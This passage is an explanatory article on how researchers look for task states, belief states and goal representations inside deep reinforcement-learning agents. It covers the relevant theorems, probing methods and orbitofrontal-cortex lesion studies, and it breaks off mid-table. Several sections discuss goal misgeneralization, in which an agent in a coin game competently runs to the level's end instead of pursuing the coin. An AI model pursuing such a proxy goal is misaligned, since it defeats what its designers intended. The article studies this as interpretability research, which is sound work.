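# Locating goal and task-state representations inside deep reinforcement learning agents

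## Task states, value estimates and goals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, the environment returns a number after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high numbers become more frequent. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network with many layers, and its designers do not specify what those layers should compute. After training, they have a record of scores and the network's weights, but they cannot read directly from either what the agent has learned to aim for.

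In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a game whose coin always lay at the far end of the level, so running to the end and getting the coin earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and still ran to the end.

An agent often has to predict rewards that depend on facts it cannot observe, such as which phase of a task it is in. Researchers can ask whether its predictions rely on an internal estimate of those facts or on something simpler. They can also ask whether reading that estimate, or a signal for a goal, from the network shows that the agent learned the wrong goal. With the coin agent, they would hope to find the fault by examining the network while the coin was still at the end of the level.

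### States, observations and value

The standard description divides time into steps. At step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $o_t$ (such as the pixels on a screen), takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The state contains everything about the present that affects what happens next, so once the state is known, the earlier history does not improve predictions. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

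The payoff for a good move may come many steps later, so agents learn to estimate the value of a state, which is the average discounted reward from that point on:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything left to chance, and the superscript $\pi$ shows that value depends on how the agent goes on to act. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 now if it arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives in 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to hurry. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

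The agent does not have the true values. It has an estimate, $\hat V$, and a training algorithm corrects that estimate from experience by means of the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\, \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

Before the step, the estimated return is $\hat V(s_t)$. After the step, the estimate becomes the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, $r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$. The error is the new estimate minus the old one, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$. Training raises $\hat V(s_t)$ when the error is positive, meaning the step went better than estimated, and lowers it when the error is negative.

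In the simplest case, the estimate is a weighted sum of features, $\hat V = w^{\top} z_t$, where $z_t$ is a list of numbers describing the situation and $w$ is a list of weights. The correction is then $\Delta w = \eta\, \delta_t\, z_t$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that scales the change. Each weight changes in proportion to the error $\delta_t$ and the strength of its feature. Once the estimates are right, single steps still produce errors, but these average to zero.

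### When the observation is not enough

These formulas take the state as input, but an agent seldom has it. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, illustrate the problem with a dog whose owner picks up the leash. A walk usually follows, but if the owner keeps his car keys under the leash, the same movement may come before a walk or a drive. Its value to the dog then depends on earlier events, such as the owner having just said that the keys were missing.

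Researchers call an environment of this kind partially observable. The task state is the information, visible or not, that an agent needs to predict future reward in its present situation; for the dog it includes the owner's intention. A hidden task state is one that the agent cannot read off the current observation and must infer. (The word has nothing to do with the "hidden units" of a neural network. The values of a network's internal units at a given moment are its network activity, or activations.)

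The ideal way to infer a hidden task state is to keep a probability for each possibility and revise all of them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Together these probabilities form the belief state. Write $b_t(i)$ for the probability, at step $t$, that the state is number $i$, given everything observed and done so far. Then

$$b_t(i) \;\propto\; P(o_t \mid s_t = i)\, \sum_j P(s_t = i \mid s_{t-1} = j,\, a_{t-1})\; b_{t-1}(j)$$

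The formula is easiest to read from the right. It multiplies the old belief in each state $j$ by the probability of moving from $j$ to $i$ after action $a_{t-1}$, then adds the results over all $j$. This sum is the predicted belief in state $i$ before the new observation arrives. The formula then multiplies this prediction by the probability of seeing $o_t$ if the state is $i$. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", since the results must still be divided by their total to make the beliefs sum to 1.

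Murphy's overview describes the belief state as a sufficient statistic for the optimal policy, so an agent that has it gains nothing from the rest of its history when choosing actions. The overview also calls computing it exactly wildly intractable in general. Hennig and colleagues add that updating the belief state requires the rules by which the environment changes and produces observations, which a learner may not know. They also note that the belief state grows with the number of possible states and keeps distinctions that don't affect reward. A network trained only to predict reward might therefore learn something like a belief state, or a cruder summary that happens to be sufficient.

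### A rich block or a poor one

Suppose trials come in blocks, and each block is either rich or poor. Each trial gives a reward of 10 units with probability 0.8 in a rich block and 0.2 in a poor one, and otherwise gives nothing. The type stays fixed within a block, the agent cannot see it, and the agent's actions do not affect the rewards. If both types are equally likely at the start, the expected reward on the first trial is $0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5$ units.

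Now the first trial pays. The belief in "rich" becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

and the expected next payment rises to $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 2 = 6.8$. After a second payment the belief is $0.64 / 0.68$, about 0.94, and the expectation about 7.65. Some other histories work out as follows. The last column is the discounted value of all payments still to come, with $\gamma = 0.9$ per trial and a block that runs on indefinitely; since the block never changes, this is just the expected payment divided by $1 - \gamma$.

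| Trials so far | Belief in "rich" | Expected next payment | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 5.00 | 50.0 |
| Paid | 0.80 | 6.80 | 68.0 |
| Paid, paid | 0.94 | 7.65 | 76.5 |
| Unpaid | 0.20 | 3.20 | 32.0 |
| Paid, unpaid | 0.50 | 5.00 | 50.0 |
| Paid four times, then unpaid | 0.98 | 7.91 | 79.1 |

The temporal-difference error is $10 + 0.9 \times 68 - 50 = 21.2$ if the first trial is rewarded and $0 + 0.9 \times 32 - 50 = -21.2$ if it is not. When both outcomes are equally likely, the expected error is zero, as it should be.

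In the last row, the agent with a belief state still expects 7.9 units after the single failure because it remembers the earlier payments. An agent that went only by the latest trial would expect 3.2, the same as if it had never seen a payment.

An agent doesn't have to compute probabilities, though. Each payment multiplies the odds on "rich" by four and each failure divides them by four, so an agent that just counts payments minus failures has all the information in the belief. A researcher looking for a probability inside such an agent might miss the count.

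The example is flawed as a test, and real experiments can have the same flaw. The discounted value equals $20 + 60\,b$, where $b$ is the belief in "rich". Any network that outputs the right value therefore also encodes the belief, as a linear function of that value, and a researcher who finds it there has learned only that the value estimate is accurate. Distinguishing the belief from the value requires a task in which two hidden states have the same value but differ in some other way. For instance, two kinds of block could give equal reward, one through the left lever and the other through the right.

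The same ambiguity affects research on the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. Neuroscientists have linked OFC activity to value, and have also proposed that the OFC represents task states, especially those an animal cannot observe.

### The actor does not consult the critic

An agent can predict reward without acting on the prediction. Many agents, including the coin agent, combine a critic, which outputs the value estimate, with an actor, which is the policy and outputs a probability for each available action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which the actor selects actions and the critic's temporal-difference error is used to update the actor. If a step goes better than the critic estimated, training makes the action just taken more probable in that situation, and if it goes worse,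 less probable.

The critic thus shapes the actor during training, but in the standard design the actor does not use the critic's value estimate to choose actions. The actor's only input is the observation, plus whatever memory the network has, so deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behavior. Some other agents do use values when they choose, either by taking the action with the highest estimate or by searching ahead and scoring the positions they reach. Since the actor and the critic learn separate things from the same experience, they can learn different proxies for the reward, as Langosco and colleagues found in the coin agent.

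Murphy notes in an overview that designers commonly build the actor and the critic as one network with two outputs, a single number for value and a list of numbers for the policy. Both outputs then depend on activity in the shared layers. A clear representation of a hidden task state in those layers may therefore be used only by the critic, in which case it may not affect the agent's behaviour.

### Task state, target signal, goal representation

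In a hypothetical variant of the coin game, a door near the end opens only if the agent has stepped on a switch earlier in the level, which is now off screen. Inside an agent trained on this game, a researcher might find activity that tracks whether the agent has pressed the switch. Whether the switch has been pressed is a task state because it affects how much reward the agent can still get and the current screen does not show it.

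The researcher might also find activity that marks the coin's position on the screen. This is a target signal, which marks where or what a possible target is, whether or not the agent pursues it. An agent that ignores coins could well have one, because coins are conspicuous, they lay next to the reward throughout training, and a network that processes images tends to separate conspicuous objects from the background.

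A goal representation is activity, or a set of weights, that determines which outcome the agent pursues. The test is whether changing it makes the agent competently pursue a different outcome. The agent must be competent because almost any damage to a network will change where it ends up. An edit has changed the goal, rather than broken something, if the agent makes its way around obstacles to a different object instead of blundering into a corner.

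Some agents are designed with separate models for state and reward. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give the example of PlaNet, which has one learned model that infers the current state, a second that predicts how the state will change, and a third that predicts reward. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and scores the results with the reward model. If the reward model has learned to pick out desirable outcomes robustly, the agent's goal is represented in that model.

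If an agent lacks such parts, its architecture does not show where to look for a goal representation. Ngo and colleagues allow that a single network trained without an explicit model could still represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activity, but they consider it an open question how much existing networks do this. They count a goal as internally represented only if the agent chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to the favoured outcome. The looser sense of goal representation above does not require prediction, so a fixed bias toward moving right would qualify if someone could find it and turn it into a competent bias toward something else.

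### Pursuing the wrong goal well

A proxy goal is an outcome that coincided with reward in training but can occur without it elsewhere, such as reaching the end of the level in the coin game. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in conditions that differ from training. Ngo and colleagues contrast it with capability misgeneralization, in which the agent acts incompetently in the new conditions. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates this with the coin game, where the designers specified the goal correctly by rewarding the agent if and only if it collected the coin, but the agent learned a different goal.

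*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen. Two settings of a network's weights may do equally well on every training level and differ only on levels outside training. Which one training produces depends on the tendencies of the learning method and on accidents such as the random starting weights. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by the model's behaviour in new conditions. The model must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires (roughly, a little extra tuning would make it do the intended task well), but its behaviour must fit some other goal. They state that the definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

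If that is right, establishing goal misgeneralization requires a behavioural test but not an examination of the network's internals. Examining the internals could still provide warning, because behaviour in training is consistent with several goals and testers can only try the changed conditions they think of. Predicting which goal an agent will pursue outside training is still a research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it in a deliberately simple setting, where agents learn to pursue one object, or two different objects one after the other.

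### Probes, baselines and interventions

A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to read a chosen variable from network or brain activity. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, a linear probe computes $\hat y = W h + c$. A researcher fits $W$ and $c$ on examples with known answers, then measures the probe's accuracy on new ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, treats high accuracy as evidence that the information is present in the activity, though high accuracy is not evidence that the network uses that information.

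Even evidence that information is present in a network means little without a baseline, which is the same probe applied to the raw input or to an untrained network. In the example of rich and poor blocks, a probe might name the type of block correctly 80 percent of the time after five trials. Guessing "rich" if the latest trial paid and "poor" if it did not would be just as accurate, so only accuracy above 80 percent is evidence that the network retains anything from earlier trials. The best possible guess from all five trials, which goes by the majority, is right about 94 percent of the time. The untrained network is needed as a baseline because random connections that feed activity back into a network preserve traces of past inputs, and a probe can recover history from those traces even if the network has learned nothing.

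Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, in which the researcher trains the probe on the examples with random labels. If the probe does nearly as well on these, its own flexibility is enough to explain its success on the real labels. For the same reason, they advise using the simplest probe that works.

A probe can decode information that the agent does not use. Activity from an earlier stage of processing may persist without any later layer using it, or the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the variable of interest. In the block task, the agent's actions do not affect its rewards, so training does not push the actor to use the block type, no matter how clearly the shared layers encode it.

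To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, that is, to change activity, weights or tissue deliberately and see whether behaviour depends on the change. One method removes the information. If the probe reads the variable along a direction $w$ in the space of activations, the researcher replaces $h$ by

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

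which deletes the part of the activity that lies along $w$ and leaves the rest alone. If performance then drops sharply, the network was probably using what the researcher removed, though the deletion may have taken other information with it. If performance holds up, the result is harder to read than it looks. Barez and colleagues warn that the network may hold a second copy, or reach the same behaviour by another route, so unchanged behaviour does not show that the information was idle. Lesions in animals raise the same difficulty.

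The other common method is activation patching. The researcher runs the network on two payments in a row, records the part of the activity that lies along the probe's direction, and inserts it into a run with two failures. The correct estimate after two failures is about 2.35 units. If the network's estimate rises toward 7.65, the inserted activity carries a task state that the value estimate uses. The researcher has to observe the actions to learn whether the actor uses it too.

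Claims about goals need even more care, because an edit can change an agent's behavior without changing its goal. Inserting "switch pressed" may send the agent to the door sooner, but it is still pursuing the same coin. Shifting the activity that marks the coin's position may draw the agent to an empty spot, which shows that it follows that signal, but its goal is still to reach a coin. To support a claim about the goal, an edit must change which outcome the agent pursues without changing its information about the level.

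## What theory says an agent must represent

The classical theory of partially observable environments explains why a belief state can replace the rest of an agent's history. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought this theory into artificial intelligence from operations research. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, write the central result as one equation. Let $\eta$ be a history, meaning everything observed and done so far, and let $b$ be the belief state that follows from it. Let $Q(\eta, a)$ be the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Then a function of the belief alone gives the same numbers:

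$$Q(\eta, a) = Q(b, a)$$

To see why, take any fixed plan, that is, a rule that settles each later action in response to whatever the agent observes. If the hidden state is $i$, the plan earns some average amount $\alpha(i)$, whatever happened earlier. An agent with belief $b$ therefore expects $\sum_i b(i)\,\alpha(i)$ from it, and the best it can do is

$$V^*(b) = \max_{\alpha} \sum_i b(i)\, \alpha(i)$$

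The history affects the optimal value only through the belief $b$. Each plan's expected value is a linear function of the belief, and the optimal value at any belief is the highest of these values. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) shows that the optimal value function is piecewise linear and convex when a finite number of steps remain. The agent can also update its belief without the earlier history, so it can discard that history.

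These results show that a belief state is enough, but not that a successful agent must have one. A history's belief state determines its value, but histories with different belief states can also have the same value. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes the classical results as constructive because they show how to build an optimal agent from beliefs but leave open whether other designs would do as well. For example, if one action is best in every hidden state, an agent can act perfectly with no memory.

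### Equal values, different beliefs

Suppose a process ends with a single reward of 0, 5 or 10, depending on which of three hidden states it is in. The agent's actions have no effect, and there is no discounting. After history A, the agent's belief over the three states is (0.5, 0, 0.5), so the reward will be either 0 or 10. After history B, the belief is (0, 1, 0), so the reward will certainly be 5. The correct value estimate is 5 in both cases, so the belief cannot be recovered from the value estimate alone.

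We now add a light that comes on before the payment. It is red in the state worth 0, green in the state worth 10, and red or green with equal probability in the state worth 5.

| | Value before the light | Value after red | Value after green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A, belief (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| History B, belief (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After history A, the light reveals the true state, and the value jumps to 0 or 10. After history B, the agent already knows the state, and the value stays at 5. If the histories are equally common, an agent whose memory is the same after both can do no better than estimate 7.5 when the light is green and 2.5 when it is red, which is off by 2.5 every time. To keep its estimates accurate, the agent has to keep the two histories distinct in memory, even though they gave the same value estimate before the light.

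This works only if the light is ambiguous on its own. If it identified the hidden state, the agent could read the new value from the light and would not need its memory.

In this task, a value network must represent the whole belief if every belief can occur. The value after green depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the 5 and 10 states, and the value after red depends on the ratio between those of the 0 and 5 states. Together with the present value, these two values determine the three probabilities. If there were a fourth hidden state, also worth 5 and with the same odds of red and green, no value estimate would depend on telling the two states worth 5 apart, so a value network would not need to represent that part of the belief (Hennig and colleagues tried networks with as few as two units).

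Lambrechts and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained recurrent networks to estimate $Q$ and measured, in bits, how much information the network activity carried about the exact belief. In some runs they added noisy observations of a random walk that did not affect reward, and measured the information about relevant and irrelevant variables separately. Networks that earned high returns carried a lot of information about the beliefs over the relevant variables. This finding covers networks produced by one training method, whereas a proof of necessity would have to cover every agent that performs well.

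### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind about world models. It defines a world model as an approximation of the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. An agent could have such a model of how the environment works without having a belief state, which describes the environment's current state, and vice versa.

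They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, whose rules do not change and in which every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state in full. It also receives a goal as an input, and it responds deterministically. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences; its depth $n$ is the length of the longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth $n$, in the sense that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem then states that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ whose error satisfies

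$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.3 and a failure rate $\delta$ of 10 percent, the bound is 0.23 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000.

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30 percent of pushes. Its goal is to push ten times and have the door open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65, so an optimal robot chooses "more" for $r = 2$ and "at most" for $r = 3$. An observer who knows nothing about the door can infer from this switch that it opens on between 26 and 36 percent of pushes. More pushes narrow the range, and a robot that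 makes mistakes makes the estimate less precise.

Long horizons are essential here. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must reach in one step while its policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability. Such an agent only needs to identify the action most likely to work.

They tested the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents mastered deeper goals. The procedure can therefore work under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes, at least in an environment this small.

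Competence at every goal is a strong assumption. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suboptimal agent that chooses actions using only the current state and goal will exceed any given failure rate below 100 percent on some sufficiently deep goal. The paper instead considers one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that isolate a transition, its policy must imply an accurate estimate of that transition's probability. The paper gives no such guarantee for other transitions, and any model built from the agent's behaviour will be wrong somewhere. With the same figures as above, the paper's bound is about 0.08 at depth 10, much tighter than 0.23. It levels off near 0.03 as depth grows, because part of it depends only on the failure rate.

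### When the agent cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues left open the case of partial observability, which matters for hidden task states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that observe only part of the environment. The failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could meet the condition by flipping a coin for each either-or goal, without its choices revealing any information. For a fixed failure rate, the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

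Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Suppose the robot must choose between one opening and $s$ failed pushes in a row. With the 30 percent door, it prefers the failures at $s = 3$, where their chance is 0.34, and the opening at $s = 4$, where that chance falls to 0.24. Those two choices alone place the door's probability of opening between 0.28 and 0.32.

The partially observable version does not prove that agents need belief states. Its goals refer to the true states, which the agent may be unable to see, and there is no penalty for slowness. Once the agent's first action has committed it to a bet, wandering at random is an optimal way to carry it out. An agent could therefore meet the requirement while ignoring every observation, and it would have a world model but no running estimate of the hidden state. Cifuentes points out that the agent may achieve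 a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred to observations instead, the result would fail, because where every state looks the same, optimal behaviour does not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from that behaviour.

Nayebi addresses memory directly. An evaluator names a sequence of actions and an event, such as "the next trial pays", and the agent bets for or against the event before the actions run. Let $p$ be the event's true probability given the history, $m = |p - \tfrac12|$ its distance from a coin flip, and $w$ the probability that the agent backs the less likely side. The agent's regret, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it gives up, is

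$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

So low regret forces $w$ to be low wherever $m$ is large, but it hardly constrains the agent when $p$ is near one half. Nayebi's result requires low regret only on average over the tests, not on each one. If half the tests have $p$ at least 0.25 away from one half, and average regret is 5 percent, the agent backs the wrong side of those tests at most 15 percent of the time.

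The memory theorem follows from comparing two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must choose a given bet with the same probability in each case. Its probabilities of betting wrong in the two cases then add up to one, so it cannot avoid some regret.

In the rich and poor blocks of the previous section, the next trial pays with probability 0.79 after four payments and a failure, and with probability 0.24 after two failures. Both histories end in an unpaid trial, so an agent that remembers only the latest trial cannot tell them apart. When it bets on whether the next trial will pay, it loses at least 35 percent of the achievable success, averaged over the two histories. An agent with low regret must therefore distinguish them, which it can do with either a probability or a count of payments minus failures.

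Nayebi shows that an agent can bet perfectly on whether a hidden fact is true without representing its exact probability. The best bet on every test is the same in an environment where the fact is true with probability 0.6 as in one where the probability is 0.9. To recover the agent's predicted probability, the evaluator must have it choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced, the choices of an agent with no regret give its predicted probability to within 0.05 (root mean square). A value estimate is more like these lottery choices than the simple bets, because it must get the size of the expected reward right.

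### Does an agent trained on one task qualify?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues and its extension by Cifuentes do not apply to the coin agent. Both require an agent that accepts a goal as input and does well across a large family of goals. The coin agent has no such input, so nobody can ask it to bet on a door.

A policy for a single task still carries some information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much for an agent that sees the full state and is optimal for one reward function. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ deterministic policies that choose by the current state alone. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, then by symmetry each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is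 optimal therefore rules out all but $1/m^n$ of those environments, which gives $n \log_2 m$ bits of information. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, in an environment that takes 1,900 independent probabilities to describe. This is exactly the number of bits needed to list the policy's action in each state, so the optimal policy carries no more information about the environment than a lookup table of the best actions.

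Nayebi's argument about memory can apply to a single task if the task itself contains the bet. In one maze that Lambrechts and colleagues used, the agent sees the treasure's position at the start, walks down a corridor where it cannot observe its own position, and must turn up or down at the end. An agent that reliably turns toward the treasure must have kept the treasure's position in some form. The argument doesn't show that the agent represents the corridor's length or anything else that doesn't affect which way it should turn.

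The theory gives no comparable guarantee for the coin agent, because tracking the coin and tracking the end of the level always led to the same reward in training. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. An agent may still learn such distinctions from the images or by accident, but its performance in training is not evidence that it has.

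### Where the information sits

None of these proofs locates anything inside a network. Richens and colleagues recover the world model by querying the policy from outside, and they say that its existence does not show that the agent uses it, for planning or anything else. The policy is a function of the network's activity, so the information has to pass through that activity somehow. But the estimate for the sticky door comes from the robot's answers to a series of bets, and each answer requires only a comparison between two options, so the number 0.3 need not appear in the network at any one moment.

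The guarantee is stronger for agents with memory, because the difference between two histories must be present in memory when the agent places its bet. Nayebi proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same sufficiently discriminating tests, and neither remembers more than the tests require, then their memories match up to an invertible recoding. The recoding can take any form that could in principle be reversed. One agent might store the payment count as a single rising number, while another might assign each count an arbitrary pattern of activity. A linear probe with one output would easily recover the count from the first agent but could miss it in the second, although both remember it equally well.

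An agent may have learned a good world model but still perform badly because it plans badly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure could then miss knowledge that a probe would find.

### Behaviour does not fix the reward

A complete world model would not determine the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues note that a researcher who knows any two of the environment, the goal and the policy can try to infer the third. Their theorem takes the goal as given. Inferring the goal from the environment and the policy is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it has no unique answer when the researcher observes the agent in only one environment.

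*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives three reasons why an agent's behaviour does not identify its reward. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. Rewards also have no natural units, so values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard these two reasons as superficial. The serious difficulty is that two rewards that really differ can make the same behaviour optimal in the environment at hand.

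They illustrate it with an agent in a grid maze that always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. It may be that only $x$ is rewarding, or that a square $y$ is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to $x$ allows. The two explanations predict the same moves from every starting square, but rearranging the walls separates them. In one new maze the agent's route shows that $y$ is rewarding, and in another the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4. If the discount factor is 0.8, a preference for $y$ at 4 steps over $x$ at 11 means that the reward at $y$ is at least $0.8^7$, or about a fifth, of the reward at $x$.

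In simulations on ten-by-ten grids, where the largest reward was 10, the best method that used a single maze still misjudged the reward of the worst square by more than 5 on average. Amin and Singh prove that if experimenters could choose the transition rules freely, they could recover the reward to any desired precision, apart from its units, and the number of environments required would grow only with the logarithm of the number of states. The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment and that the experimenters see what it would do in every state. A trained network is not guaranteed to behave optimally in a new maze, so an odd choice there could reflect either a different goal or incompetence.

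The coin agent's training levels are like the first maze, and even a perfect model of the game would give no reason to prefer one of the two possible rewards over the other. Moving the coin corresponds to rearranging the walls.

Amin and Singh's result concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't rule out finding the goal inside the network, whose weights already determine what the agent will do when the coin moves. But the theorems don't show which part of the network to examine or whether the goal takes a form a researcher could recognise.

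## What animals lose when the orbitofrontal cortex is damaged or silenced

The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is a candidate for where the brain keeps its task states, and neuroscientists can test this by destroying the tissue or switching it off for a while. Animals without an OFC can still learn which choice is rewarded, and can reverse what they learned when the rewards change, but the reversals take them longer. To explain this, Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues proposed in *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space* (2014) that these animals lack part of the current task state.

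Wilson and colleagues propose that the OFC combines what the animal senses with what it remembers of earlier stimuli, choices and rewards to label the animal's current position in the task. Other brain regions then learn values for these labels. Without the OFC, an animal still has the states it can tell apart with its senses, which they call stimulus-bound, but it treats two situations that look alike as one. The proposal predicts that damage will do little harm in tasks where everything relevant is visible, and much more where the animal must remember or infer something.

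### One state or two

In an experiment that Butter published in 1969, monkeys pushed aside a plaque on the left or the right to get food. Only one side had food, and once a monkey chose that side on 90 percent of trials, the food moved to the other side, for a total of five reversals. Monkeys with OFC lesions learned the first side as well as the controls did, but made more errors on the reversals.

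Wilson and colleagues simulated both groups with the same learning rule. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and receiving reward $r$, the simulated monkey updates the value of that action by

$$Q(a,s) \leftarrow Q(a,s) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a,s)\,], \qquad \alpha = 0.03$$

and it chooses the right side with probability

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[Q(\text{right},s) - Q(\text{left},s)]}}, \qquad \beta = 3$$

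The intact and lesioned monkeys differ only in their states. The intact monkey uses its last action and outcome to distinguish a "food on the right" state from a "food on the left" state. The lesioned monkey has a single state for both situations because they look identical.

The model chooses the correct side 90 percent of the time once the two values differ by 0.73, which takes about 43 rewarded choices starting from zero. When the food moves, the lesioned monkey has to undo this learning. Each unrewarded choice reduces the old value by only 3 percent, so it takes 23 to halve it. The intact monkey instead enters its second state, where it has nothing to unlearn. When the food moves back, it returns to the first state, where the old values are unchanged, so a single surprising outcome is enough to reverse its preference. The model therefore reproduces both the lesioned monkey's normal first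 learning and its slow reversals. If rewards were random, one outcome would not be enough to identify the state, and the intact monkey would need something like a belief state.

The same scheme can also account for a more severe deficit. Mishkin and colleagues (1969) always put the reward on the option a monkey had not chosen last time, with a five-second delay between trials. Healthy monkeys reached about 90 percent correct, while monkeys with OFC lesions were still at chance after 2,000 trials. A model with only one state also stays at chance, because no fixed preference can produce alternation. When Miller and Orbach (1972) removed the delay, lesioned monkeys could learn to alternate, which Wilson and colleagues take as a sign that the monkeys could still learn values. A simple loss of short-term memory would explain both results equally well.

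The model also makes predictions about extinction, in which an action is no longer rewarded and the animal gradually stops doing it. Healthy animals often resume the action after a long break, and relearn it quickly if the reward returns. In the two-state model, this happens because the old value survives in the state where the last action was rewarded. With one state, extinction erases the old value, so lesioned animals should not resume the action and should relearn it no faster than they first learned it.

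The simulation is a weaker test for tasks that require planning. Pickens and colleagues (2003) taught rats that a light signalled food, then paired the food with a poison that caused indigestion. Healthy rats then responded less to the light, although illness had never followed the light itself. Rats with OFC lesions showed no such drop. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the OFC supplies the food state that a healthy rat imagines when it sees the light. They simulate the lesion by switching off planning, so the simulation assumes their proposal.

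Some of the older lesions also damaged nerve fibres that pass through the OFC. Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020) point out in *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* that removing the OFC by suction impaired reversal learning in monkeys, but killing its cells with a toxin that spares these fibres did not. Part of the classic deficit may therefore come from cutting connections between other regions. This objection doesn't apply to rodent experiments that silenced the cells and left the fibres intact.

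### Dopamine errors after a lesion

Midbrain dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that resembles the temporal-difference error. They respond strongly to an unexpected reward, and less once the animal has learned to predict it. Since the prediction depends on how the animal divides the task into states, merging two states should distort the errors in a specific way.

Takahashi and several of the same researchers tested this in rats in 2011. They damaged the OFC on one side only, which left behaviour equal in the damaged and control groups, and recorded dopamine neurons on that side. An odour told the rat to go to the left well, go to the right well, or choose. One well gave a drop of liquid after half a second, and the other after one to seven seconds. After 60 trials, the wells swapped delays. In the third block, one well gave two drops and the other gave one, both promptly, and in the fourth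 the wells swapped amounts.

In a simplified version of the 2014 model, a rat predicts the probability of a drop at a given moment, and its error when a drop arrives is 1 minus that probability. If the rat visits both wells equally often, it learns a separate prediction for each well when it represents them as different states, but only the average when it merges them.

| Change at the well | Drop | Error over the block, separate states | Error over the block, merged states | Firing in lesioned rats |
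|---|---|---|---|---|
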